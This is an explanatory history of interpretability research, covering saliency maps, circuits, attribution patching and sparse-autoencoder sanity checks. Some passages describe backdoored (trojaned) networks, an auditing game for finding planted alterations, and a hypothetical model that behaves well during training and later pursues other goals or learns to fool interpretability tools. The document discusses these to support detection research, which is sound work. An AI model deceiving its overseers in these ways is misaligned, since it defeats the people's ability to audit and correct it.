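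In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggest that saliency maps may fail to help people because they look meaningful but have nothing to do with the model. That could explain some of the disappointing results, but Grad-CAM's maps depended on the model's weights in the randomization test and still did not help people predict the question-answering model's behavior. A faithful map can fail because it is too complicated or omits what the person needs.

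People can also benefit from a type of map that has failed a technical test. Alqaraawi and colleagues found a benefit from LRP maps of a VGG-16 network, although Sixt and colleagues had shown that LRP maps of the same architecture can be almost identical for different classes. Such a map could still show people the parts of a cat that matter for any label. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias when people judge a map by eye, and Ju and colleagues raise the same objection to grading maps of text against words that people have tagged as positive or negative.

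Asking people to predict a model's output is a more reliable test of an explanation than asking their opinion of it, but it measures only what they know about the model's behaviour. Suppose one classifier detects wolves by the snow and another by the bluish light that snow reflects, and the two agree on every photograph in the test. People told that both classifiers rely on snow could predict both perfectly, but the explanation would be wrong about one of them. To tell the classifiers apart, a researcher would have to change the light without changing the snow and see which one's output changes, which doesn't require participants.

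User studies can still provide some evidence about faithfulness if they compare the real map with a convincing fake, such as the control map in Colin and colleagues' study or the maps of another model in Chu and colleagues' trial. If people do better with the real map, it must contain some information about the model, but its details could still be wrong. Much the same is true of a map that passes a randomization test.

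More recent work has applied the prediction test to language models, often with another language model in place of the human participant. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark, points out that if a model usually answers correctly, an "explanation" that just supplies correct answers will help predict it, even if the method that produced the explanation had no access to the model's internals. The benchmark therefore tests predictions on questions that differ systematically from the examples, where extending the observed pattern should work less well. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* adds that a language model acting as the participant can bypass the explanation. It also cites a 2025 study by Limpijankit and others in which the benefit of explanations, as with heatmaps, depended on the task, and was greater for tasks that depend on a skill than for tasks that depend on knowledge.

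## What safety researchers wrote, and whether the findings caused the split

Explainable AI researchers responded to the doubts about saliency maps with benchmarks and user studies. Olah's group, which had worked alongside several of the critics at Google Brain, spent the same years learning to read a network's weights. The group's writing from that time gives only limited support to the idea that the failure of the maps led them to this work.

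### Attribution inside the network

Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five co-authors published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018, seven months before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. *Building Blocks* cites Kindermans and colleagues' paper on shifted inputs, which was then four months old. Olah and his co-authors conceded that many attribution techniques were unreliable. They also raised the possibility that attribution itself was flawed, because an output can come from interactions between inputs that a list of separate scores doesn't capture.

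They kept attribution anyway, because their main complaints were that saliency maps use pixels and usually cover only one class at a time. A pixel means little apart from its neighbours, its value changes with the brightness of the photograph, and it is far removed from a concept like "Labrador retriever". So they attributed the classification to units in the hidden layers, the layers between input and output, and labelled each unit with a generated image that strongly activates it. A user could then ask whether the floppy ear detected at some position mattered for "Labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of a pixel did.

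The score for a unit with activation $a_i$ was

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_i}$$

which is input times gradient with activations in place of pixels. Olah and co-authors said that the exact method didn't matter for their purposes and that a better one could replace it. They also altered the backward pass. Their network, GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), has layers that keep only the largest value in each small patch, and these layers left noise and checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To keep the noise from dominating their demonstrations, they spread the gradient over the whole patch and cancelled the checkerboard. They did not test whether the cleaner pictures were also more accurate, the same question that Smilkov and colleagues had left open for SmoothGrad.

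They considered attribution between adjacent layers to be on firm ground. A unit adds up the activations below it, each multiplied by a weight:

$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i+b_j$$

The term $w_{ji}a_i$ is what unit $i$ adds to unit $j$. Activation times gradient gives exactly this number. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley approach also give it when the baseline is zero, because the sum is linear.

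The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, on which those last two methods disagree, is a good test of the argument. For positive inputs, a small network can compute it as

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=\underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)}_{p}-\underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)}_{q}$$

At $(1,3)$, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from $p$, which in turn comes entirely from $x_1$. The sum that goes into $q$ is −2, to which $x_1$ contributes 1 and $x_2$ contributes −3. None of these values depend on the choice of attribution method. The methods disagree only when someone wants a single score for the effect of $x_2$ through both layers, which is 0 by Integrated Gradients and ½ by the Shapley approach. Even within one layer, activation times gradient would give $x_2$ no credit for switching $q$ off, because the gradient of $q$ is zero once it is off. To see that effect, one has to look at the sum before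 the ReLU.

The argument therefore holds for neighbouring layers, but the path from a hidden unit to a class score usually crosses several layers. Olah and co-authors gave no measurements for these longer paths and reported only that, in their experience, attribution to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to the input.

Studying a model's internal neurons introduced a new source of error, because researchers could mislabel what a neuron responds to. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but even there it reported "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. The paper treated reliability as important partly for safety reasons, since a model trained to look good through an interpretability tool might learn to produce misleading results in it.

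The article came from the same circle as the critiques, before researchers had split into separate camps. Justin Gilmer, a co-author of *Sanity Checks*, stood in as its editor at Distill. Qiqi Yan, one of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, reviewed it, and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of *SmoothGrad*, gave detailed feedback.

### From attribution to weights

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), by then at OpenAI, proposed in *Zoom In* that networks consist of meaningful features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative and their evidence for the last one anecdotal.

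One of their circuits detects cars. The weights between two units in a convolutional network form a small grid, with one number for each relative position. From these weights, a researcher can see without any photograph that the car unit responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, however, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which makes the weights much harder to read.

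In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also said they thought interpretability had no shared standard for evaluating research. They quoted Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written *Sanity Checks*: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." They wrote that other researchers wanted benchmarks and user studies, and that evaluations tended to measure whether a method is useful rather than whether it produces true statements. They preferred to study a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

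A conference talk from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), gives two examples. When the group removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The group also hand-wrote a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

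These tests are harder to pass than the weight test, because nobody could use noise generated from the weights to predict which animals the network will get wrong after a particular edit. But Olah and colleagues admitted that statements about circuits are much narrower in scope than statements about a model's behaviour. At the time of the talk, they judged that they understood about 3,000 of one network's 10,000 neurons "quite well".

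The case for circuits doesn't depend on saliency maps having failed. *Zoom In* contrasts circuits with work that seeks simple explanations of an entire network's behaviour, whereas a saliency map explains one output. The talk includes only the remark that reverse engineering "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". Evan Hubinger came a little closer to describing saliency maps in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post based on long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger reported that Olah hoped to turn a whole network into code that people could understand, whereas much other work tried to approximate what networks do in particular cases. Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation and might not match what Olah believed.

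After several members of the group had moved to the AI company Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. As quoted in Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), it means "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", the type of network behind modern language models. Elhage and colleagues compared this to recovering readable source code from the machine instructions of a compiled program. Even a perfectly faithful saliency map would not meet this definition, just as finding out exactly which bytes of an input file changed a program's output would not recover any of its source code.

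### What the name was for

The direct evidence of a link comes from Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce two statements that Olah posted on social media in 2024. In one, Olah recalled introducing the term to distinguish the work on circuits from much of what others were doing around 2018, "notably saliency maps", which many colleagues at Google Brain viewed with deep scepticism. In the other, Olah described a walk, shortly before leaving Google Brain, with a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps and remarked that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like this colleague to realize that circuits were quite different and to give them a second look.

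Nobody is better placed than Olah to explain the choice of word, and the story fits the other evidence, since *Sanity Checks* came mostly from researchers at Google Brain. An earlier telling partly confirms it. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah mentioned a colleague of many years who had said, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was bullshit. But Olah didn't mention saliency maps in that version, so the link to them, which matters most here, rests on one person's memory some six years later. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat it as confirmed because Olah said it more than once, but repetition by the same person is weak confirmation. They also thank Olah for discussing their paper with them.

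The statements also explain only the name, not why the work began. Olah had compared neural networks to computer programs as early as 2015 and published on visualizing individual neurons in 2017, so the interest in internals predated most of the critiques. The scepticism at Google Brain may have helped shift that interest from neurons to weights, and the timing would fit, but *Zoom In*, the conference talk and Hubinger's post don't give it as a reason.

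Other insider histories have the same limitation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to understand how neural networks work internally, but acknowledges that his view is based on what he personally saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Planted triggers and a blank map

Safety researchers later used the findings to argue against saliency maps. Stephen Casper made a detailed case in 2023, citing *Sanity Checks* and the studies in which maps rarely helped people predict what a model would do. Casper also had new evidence from networks with a *trojan*, a planted flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image.

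In such an image, the trigger should be what matters, so Casper and colleagues compared each map with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They tested 16 methods from Captum, a public software library, and scored each by the average absolute difference between map and mask. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one nearly always did worse than a map of all zeros.

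This sounds devastating, but the blank map is an odd opponent. Suppose that the trigger covers a share $p$ of the image, that a map's average value on the trigger is $v$, and that its average magnitude elsewhere is $\varepsilon$. The blank map's error is $p$, so the other map wins only if

$$p(1-v)+(1-p)\,\varepsilon<p\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{v}{\varepsilon}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a trigger that covers 4% of the image, the ratio has to exceed 24. A map in which the trigger is 20 times as bright as everything else would therefore score worse than the blank map, even though the trigger would be easy to see. Casper acknowledged that a map can be informative without matching the whole mask. Casper also pointed out that the blank map is easy to beat, because a map that lit up only a single pixel of the trigger would score better.

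The only consistent winner was the occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus (2013). Covering a patch of background in a trojaned image should barely change the model's output, so an occlusion map should be close to zero there, and the score rewards maps that are. The benchmark is reasonable evidence that most maps are noisy away from the trigger, but much weaker evidence about whether they would help someone find it.

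Casper's broader argument doesn't depend on the benchmark. A saliency map describes how a model responds to one existing input, so it can't help people learn much about inputs they haven't tried. Casper thought people could learn as much by looking at which test images produce which outputs, and knew of no paper that compared the two methods.

Colin and colleagues had come close to that comparison, because their control group saw the same examples without maps. Grad-CAM therefore helped people with huskies and wolves beyond what they could learn from the examples alone, but not with foxes. A person who has learned that snow matters can also apply that to unfamiliar photographs. Casper's argument is strongest for behaviour that none of the available inputs set off, such as a trojan whose trigger nobody has seen, and the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on unknown cues supports it in such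 cases.

Casper knew of one case in which attribution had taught people something new about a model. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) were looking for texts that would fool a language classifier. People used attribution scores for each token (a word or part of one) to choose which parts of a text to change, which helped them find more effective attacks. The method took a lot of human effort and searched only near existing examples, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to scale. The scores didn't need to be especially faithful, because people could run the classifier after each change to see whether it had worked.

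Casper wrote five years after *Sanity Checks*, when mechanistic interpretability already had a name and a following, so this argument can't have caused the split. Casper thought safety researchers' own interpretability work had similar problems, and wasn't arguing for circuits.

### Others who saw the same findings

Most of the researchers who found failures in saliency maps did not go on to study circuits. Adebayo studied which bugs a saliency map can help detect, and Hooker built the ROAR benchmark. This suggests that the findings alone were not enough to move researchers to circuits, since the people who made them would likely have moved first.

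Kim, a co-author of both the shift experiments and *Sanity Checks*, developed concept methods. TCAV, the best known, came out in November 2017, the same month as the shift experiments. The user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one hidden layer, which gives a direction $v$ that stands for "striped". For each image of a class, say zebras, TCAV then computes

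$$\nabla_a S_c(a)\cdot v$$

where $a$ is the layer's activations and $S_c$ the class score. The result is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score, and TCAV reports the share of zebra images for which it is. Kim thus kept the gradient but moved it from pixels to directions in a hidden layer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* did almost the same and notes the resemblance. Looking inside the network was at that point common ground between people who later ended up in different communities.

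Cynthia Rudin argued more radically in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. In her terms, an interpretable model is designed to be understandable, while a black box can only be explained after the fact. People can read a short list of rules directly, without relying on a saliency map that might be unfaithful. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this position has lost support as AI has become more capable. Interpretable models are often less accurate, and a readable design doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model.

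Researchers who worked on language had less saliency-map work to abandon, because they had only occasionally borrowed the method from computer vision. Since about 2016 they had mostly studied the internals of their models, including individual neurons. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the field's main conferences.

They also had a debate of their own over attention. In an attention layer, the model combines vectors $u_i$ for the words of a text, using weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1:

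$$o=\sum_i\alpha_i u_i$$

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that a large attention weight $\alpha_i$ does not necessarily mean that word $i$ mattered. They reported that attention weights often did not match other measures of importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. For example, if two words both have the value 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Words in a real model can easily have similar values, because earlier layers mix information between them.

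Wiegreffe and Pinter responded the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the existence of another set of weights doesn't discredit the set the model learned, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines explanation. Much of the disagreement was over whether an explanation must be faithful by definition, and the debate helped establish the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Other researchers proposed measures that take more of the model into account than the raw weights do.

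Researchers in natural language processing even had a result similar to saliency maps' failed randomization tests. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many probes that weren't carefully designed seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded with control tasks, simpler probes and experiments that change the activations, but they didn't form a separate community.

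The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Attention weights and activations are both inside the network, so language researchers who lost faith in one method could try another without changing their subject. Researchers who lost faith in heatmaps of pixels had to make a larger change to study the network's internals.

### Safety, money and language models

Even working saliency maps could not have given safety researchers what they wanted. In *Interpretability* (2021), Olah distinguished problems that developers can anticipate, which testing should catch, from those that nobody thought to test for. In the extreme case, a model might behave well throughout training because it understands that it is in training, and then pursue other goals. In the 2023 talk, Olah said that safety ideally requires a statement that the model will never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation it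 could be in. Olah called this goal ambitious and "kind of crazy". Saliency maps cover only the inputs they are computed for.

These aims were in place by 2019, when Olah's team was already playing what Hubinger called an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Saliency maps would help little in this game, because the player would first have to guess that pictures of dogs with cats were worth checking. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated much the same weakness with unknown cues in 2022, at least three years after the aims that made it matter were in place.

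Safety researchers would therefore probably have started studying model internals even if every saliency method had passed every test, though perhaps later, less confidently, or under another name. In 2021, Olah warned that interpretability research can become "untethered" and describe things that don't correspond to what is happening in the model. This warning may reflect the experience with saliency maps, but it doesn't mention them. Olah recommended describing other results in terms of circuits as a check.

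The 2021 text also set conditions for funding. Olah wrote it for the *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that offered up to $1 million per proposal. Projects on interpretability had to map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand. Their methods also had to be able to find algorithms that nobody had anticipated and have a plausible path to explaining a whole network, so even an excellent saliency method would not have qualified. Other funders with ties to the safety movement spent millions on similar work, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, and a training program for safety researchers called MATS became a main way into the field for people from outside machine learning.

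The two groups also published in different places. Academic machine learning rewarded conference papers that set benchmark records, and the journal Distill was meant partly to give researchers credit for other kinds of work. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums or at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers opposed publishing it at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI.

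Publication counts show the separation. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They found 960 works for 2024 under "interpretable machine learning" and 23 under "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They caution that the database leaves out blogs and that many relevant papers don't use the term, so the gap partly reflects where people published. "Explainable artificial intelligence" returned two works for 2017 and 22 for 2018. Researchers had hardly begun to publish under that name when the critiques appeared, so it is more accurate to say that the two communities grew up side by side than that one broke away from the other.

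The move to language models then created a division that saliency maps can hardly explain. In 2020, computer vision still dominated machine learning. More than three times as many papers at the ICML conference cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in this setting interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, and circuits really were new. From 2021, Olah's colleagues at Anthropic studied language models, and many newcomers followed, often because they feared that these models might threaten humanity's survival. Researchers already in the field had been studying neurons, attention and activations for five years. The best-documented clash in this history is between the newcomers and these researchers, and neither group relied mainly on saliency maps.

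Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, describe the two groups as united by the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe make the weaker claim that both groups were motivated by social responsibility, curiosity and a desire for better tools, but that many on the mechanistic side in particular worried about catastrophic risk.

Some safety researchers stayed interested in explainable AI. In April 2021 Peter Hase, who had run the user study with Bansal, and Owen Shen posted summaries of 70 recent papers on interpretability and explainability to the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. Others came to support mechanistic work only gradually. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), the safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he was significantly more optimistic about it than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah much of the credit for championing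 it in the meantime.

### Objections to the separation

Language researchers complained that newcomers ignored their work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper on controlling language models failed to engage with about five years of research on its topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and suggested in 2024 that "mechanistic" mainly described the authors' social network. Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, since they belong to the language side of this dispute and Wiegreffe took part in the attention debate, but their examples are concrete. One concerns *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, counted the technique as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper called ROME,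 but classed that paper as non-mechanistic. Language researchers had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

The word "mechanistic" has become hard to define. In the strictest sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe identify, it covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. That definition includes much work by language researchers and excludes much of the work labeled mechanistic. People also use the word for any study of a model's internals, for anything the mechanistic community produces, or for interpretability research in general. The name was supposed to exclude gradient-based attribution, but the community now uses that method too.

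Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI. That is reasonable if explainable AI includes every attempt to understand a model, but it hides a difference in aims. A patient who wants to know why a model rejected an insurance claim needs something different from an auditor looking for hidden behaviour in a language model, and that might still be true if both used the same tools.

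Some critics also object to the motive behind the name. They argue that it served to distance Olah's research from methods with known weaknesses, while mechanistic methods repeatedly failed in the same ways and their users ignored the researchers who had already studied those failures. The complaint about ignored work is well supported for research on language models from 2021 onwards. It is weaker for the original circuits research on images, where reading algorithms from the weights of hidden layers was a real departure from earlier methods. A new name was a fair way to mark that difference, but whether the new methods are more reliable depends on how they perform on the kinds of test that saliency maps failed.

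## Mechanistic methods under the same tests

Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps. Within a few years, researchers in the new field were also multiplying activations by gradients, to estimate which parts of a language model mattered for an answer. They could test these estimates by experiment more easily than researchers using saliency maps could, but several faults of the older methods recurred in new forms.

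### Gradients as a shortcut

Researchers often locate a circuit by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the answer to "John". A researcher reruns the changed prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the original prompt, and measures how much the score for "Mary" rises relative to the score for "John". If this restores the answer "Mary", the activation probably carries information about which name is repeated.

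Every activation needs its own run, which soon becomes too expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching, the technique in Nanda's post, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

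Here $m$ is the measured quantity, such as the difference between the scores for the two names, and the gradient comes from the run that the researcher would have altered. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for testing every attention head (a unit that moves information between words) at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The formula is activation times gradient, as in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, with the other prompt's activation as the baseline. Nanda began the project at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to Olah and three colleagues there, so Olah's own team helped bring gradients back into use. Unlike a pixel's importance score, the estimate predicts something measurable, the result of an experiment that anyone with access to the model can run.

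The prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose the metric depends on one activation as $m(a)=\max(0,a-1)$, and patching moves $a$ from 0 to 3. The metric rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. The gradient is 0 at $a=0$, which gives an estimate of $3\times0=0$, and 1 at $a=3$, which gives $3\times1=3$. Early gradient maps had the same saturation problem. Here the estimate is too low or too high depending on which run the researcher used to compute the gradient.

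Nanda found that the gradient-based estimate worked well for the outputs of individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small. It worked poorly for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, because replacing the whole total is a large change and gradients are reliable only for small ones.

Kramár and colleagues traced many of the misses to attention weights, which hardly respond to a small change when they are near 0 or 1. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Other misses came from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second path by 10%, the estimate is $10-9.9=0.1$, a tenth of the true value. To catch such neurons, they blocked the gradient at one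 layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a ten-layer version of this example, blocking the later layer gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.1. The total is 10.8, which their formula divides by nine to get 1.2, close to the true effect of 1.

### What direct patching can check

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to rank the components, then patch the top ones to measure their actual effects. In the example with $\max(0,a-1)$, patching would correct the estimate of 3 to 2. The estimate of 0 is more dangerous, because that component would never rank high enough to be patched. To limit this risk, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an effect they could still have missed. This calculation assumes that the effects of the components in a group roughly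 add up.

In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than any alternative tested, and a corrected version usually improved on it. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on two unrelated sentences than on carefully matched prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to the connections between components. They deleted the connections with the lowest scores and outperformed earlier automatic methods that used real patching.

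Pixel maps often lacked such a check because covering or deleting pixels produced images unlike those the network was trained on. A patched activation at least has a value that occurs on a real prompt, though that value may never occur together with the activations around it. The matched prompts also define a specific question that researchers can answer by running the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues had advised.

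The answer still depends on how the researcher sets up the experiment. Suppose either of two heads, A or B, is enough to produce "Mary". Copying A's activation from the "Mary" run into the "John" run restores "Mary", so A looks decisive. Copying A's activation from the "John" run into the "Mary" run changes nothing, because B still produces "Mary", so A looks irrelevant. If the model needs both heads, the two results swap. Some heads in GPT-2 Small also take over when a researcher disables another head, which hides the disabled head's role.

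A common way of scoring a patch can mislead too. Researchers often report the share of the original behaviour that the patch recovers:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{altered prompt}}}{m_{\text{original prompt}}-m_{\text{altered prompt}}}$$

If the original prompt gives a score difference of 3 and the altered one gives −3, a patch that destroys the model's ability to choose a name gives about 0, which the formula converts to $(0+3)/6$, or 50% recovery. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) noted how little researchers agreed on such details. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) wrote a guide to the metrics and their pitfalls, *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers can therefore reliably catch a wrong estimate of a patch's result by running the patch, but this won't reveal a badly chosen comparison.

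### Circuits built from learned features

A circuit made of neurons is hard to read because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few features at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $z_j$, called latents, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

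$$x\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training adjusts the directions $d_j$, the constant $b$ and the rule that computes the latents, so that the reconstruction is accurate with few latents active. Researchers hope that each $d_j$ will match something the model represents, such as legal language or words of praise.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues built circuits from latents and estimated each latent's effect by attribution patching. They also used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over several points between the old and new values, as Integrated Gradients does. In the example above, the average gradient between 0 and 3 is $\tfrac23$, so the estimate is $3\times\tfrac23=2$, which is the true effect.

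Ameisen and colleagues (2025) went further and replaced part of the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the procedure. Between its attention layers, a language model has layers called MLPs that process each word separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLPs that is made of sparse features, each of which can add to the output of its own layer and of all later ones. For one prompt, they then draw an *attribution graph*, in which an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

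$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the rate at which it changes the input to the second. They hold the attention weights fixed and block any route that passes through other features. What remains is a sum, so activation times gradient is exact here for the same reason that it was between neighbouring layers in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and saturation can't occur.

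The graph has other sources of error. The substitute only approximates the MLPs, so the graph may miss part of the computation or show steps that the real model doesn't take. Dombrowski and colleagues' smoothed saliency maps had the same weakness because they described a copy of the network instead of the original. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Researchers must also prune and group the features to make the graph readable. They can test an arrow by changing the feature in the original model, but this checks only the arrows they chose to draw.

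### Autoencoders for untrained models

All of this depends on whether the features are real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the weight-randomization test to check whether the usual quality measures can detect this. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing. In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) or leaving them as trained. Another version was the model before its first training step.

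An autoencoder has too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model grade them. They show the model text that activates a latent and ask it to describe the latent. In a separate prompt, they give it the description and passages with some tokens marked, and ask whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Heap and colleagues graded 100 latents per autoencoder this way. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smaller ones. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar for the two versions.

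Their control explains how a random model can do so well. They took the trained model and gave every occurrence of every token a fresh random embedding, so that "papers" never looked the same twice. The scores fell almost to chance. A random network therefore seems to score well because it preserves differences between tokens that are already present in its input. Heap and colleagues show how this could happen when a layer only multiplies by a matrix. If an input is a sparse combination of features, $x=Dz$, then

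$$Wx=(WD)z$$

for any matrix $W$. Random weights change the directions but keep the same sparse list $z$, and an autoencoder can look for that list afterwards. In experiments with artificial data, random layers with ReLUs also seemed to make some inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

The latents differed, however. In the random models, sampled latents were active on single words such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. A latent that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, about 2.1. In the trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same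 way. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

The scores failed the test, but that doesn't mean the autoencoders did. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps themselves and found that some hardly changed, whereas Heap and colleagues compared scores, which can be the same for two very different sets of latents. Heap and colleagues seem to have come round to stating it this way. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but they now say explicitly that autoencoders may well find more in a trained model than in a random one.

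Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the wider gap Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that language differs from chess because a rare word usually stands for a specific idea, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. This is plausible, but it also means that the overlap they found might not appear in other kinds of data. All of their main experiments used one family of language models and one collection of text.

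### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the researchers fixed the directions $d_j$ at random values and trained only the rule that activates the latents. In another, they trained the directions and thresholds but used fixed random values for the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. In a milder version, they let the directions move during training but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. If the standard measures detect real features, a fully trained autoencoder should score much higher on them than any of these versions.

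The paper concludes that the random versions match fully trained ones. That is a fair conclusion for the mild version, which scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. It also did at least as well at causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about the city. But the strictly random versions often did clearly worse. Fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With another type of autoencoder, fixed random directions explained 58% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for full training.

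The mild version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature that would be useful. In the main model that Korznikov and colleagues used, activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. There is plenty of room to learn something real within the limit. They also observed that ordinary training leaves the directions near their starting points, in which case the limit may hardly restrict anything.

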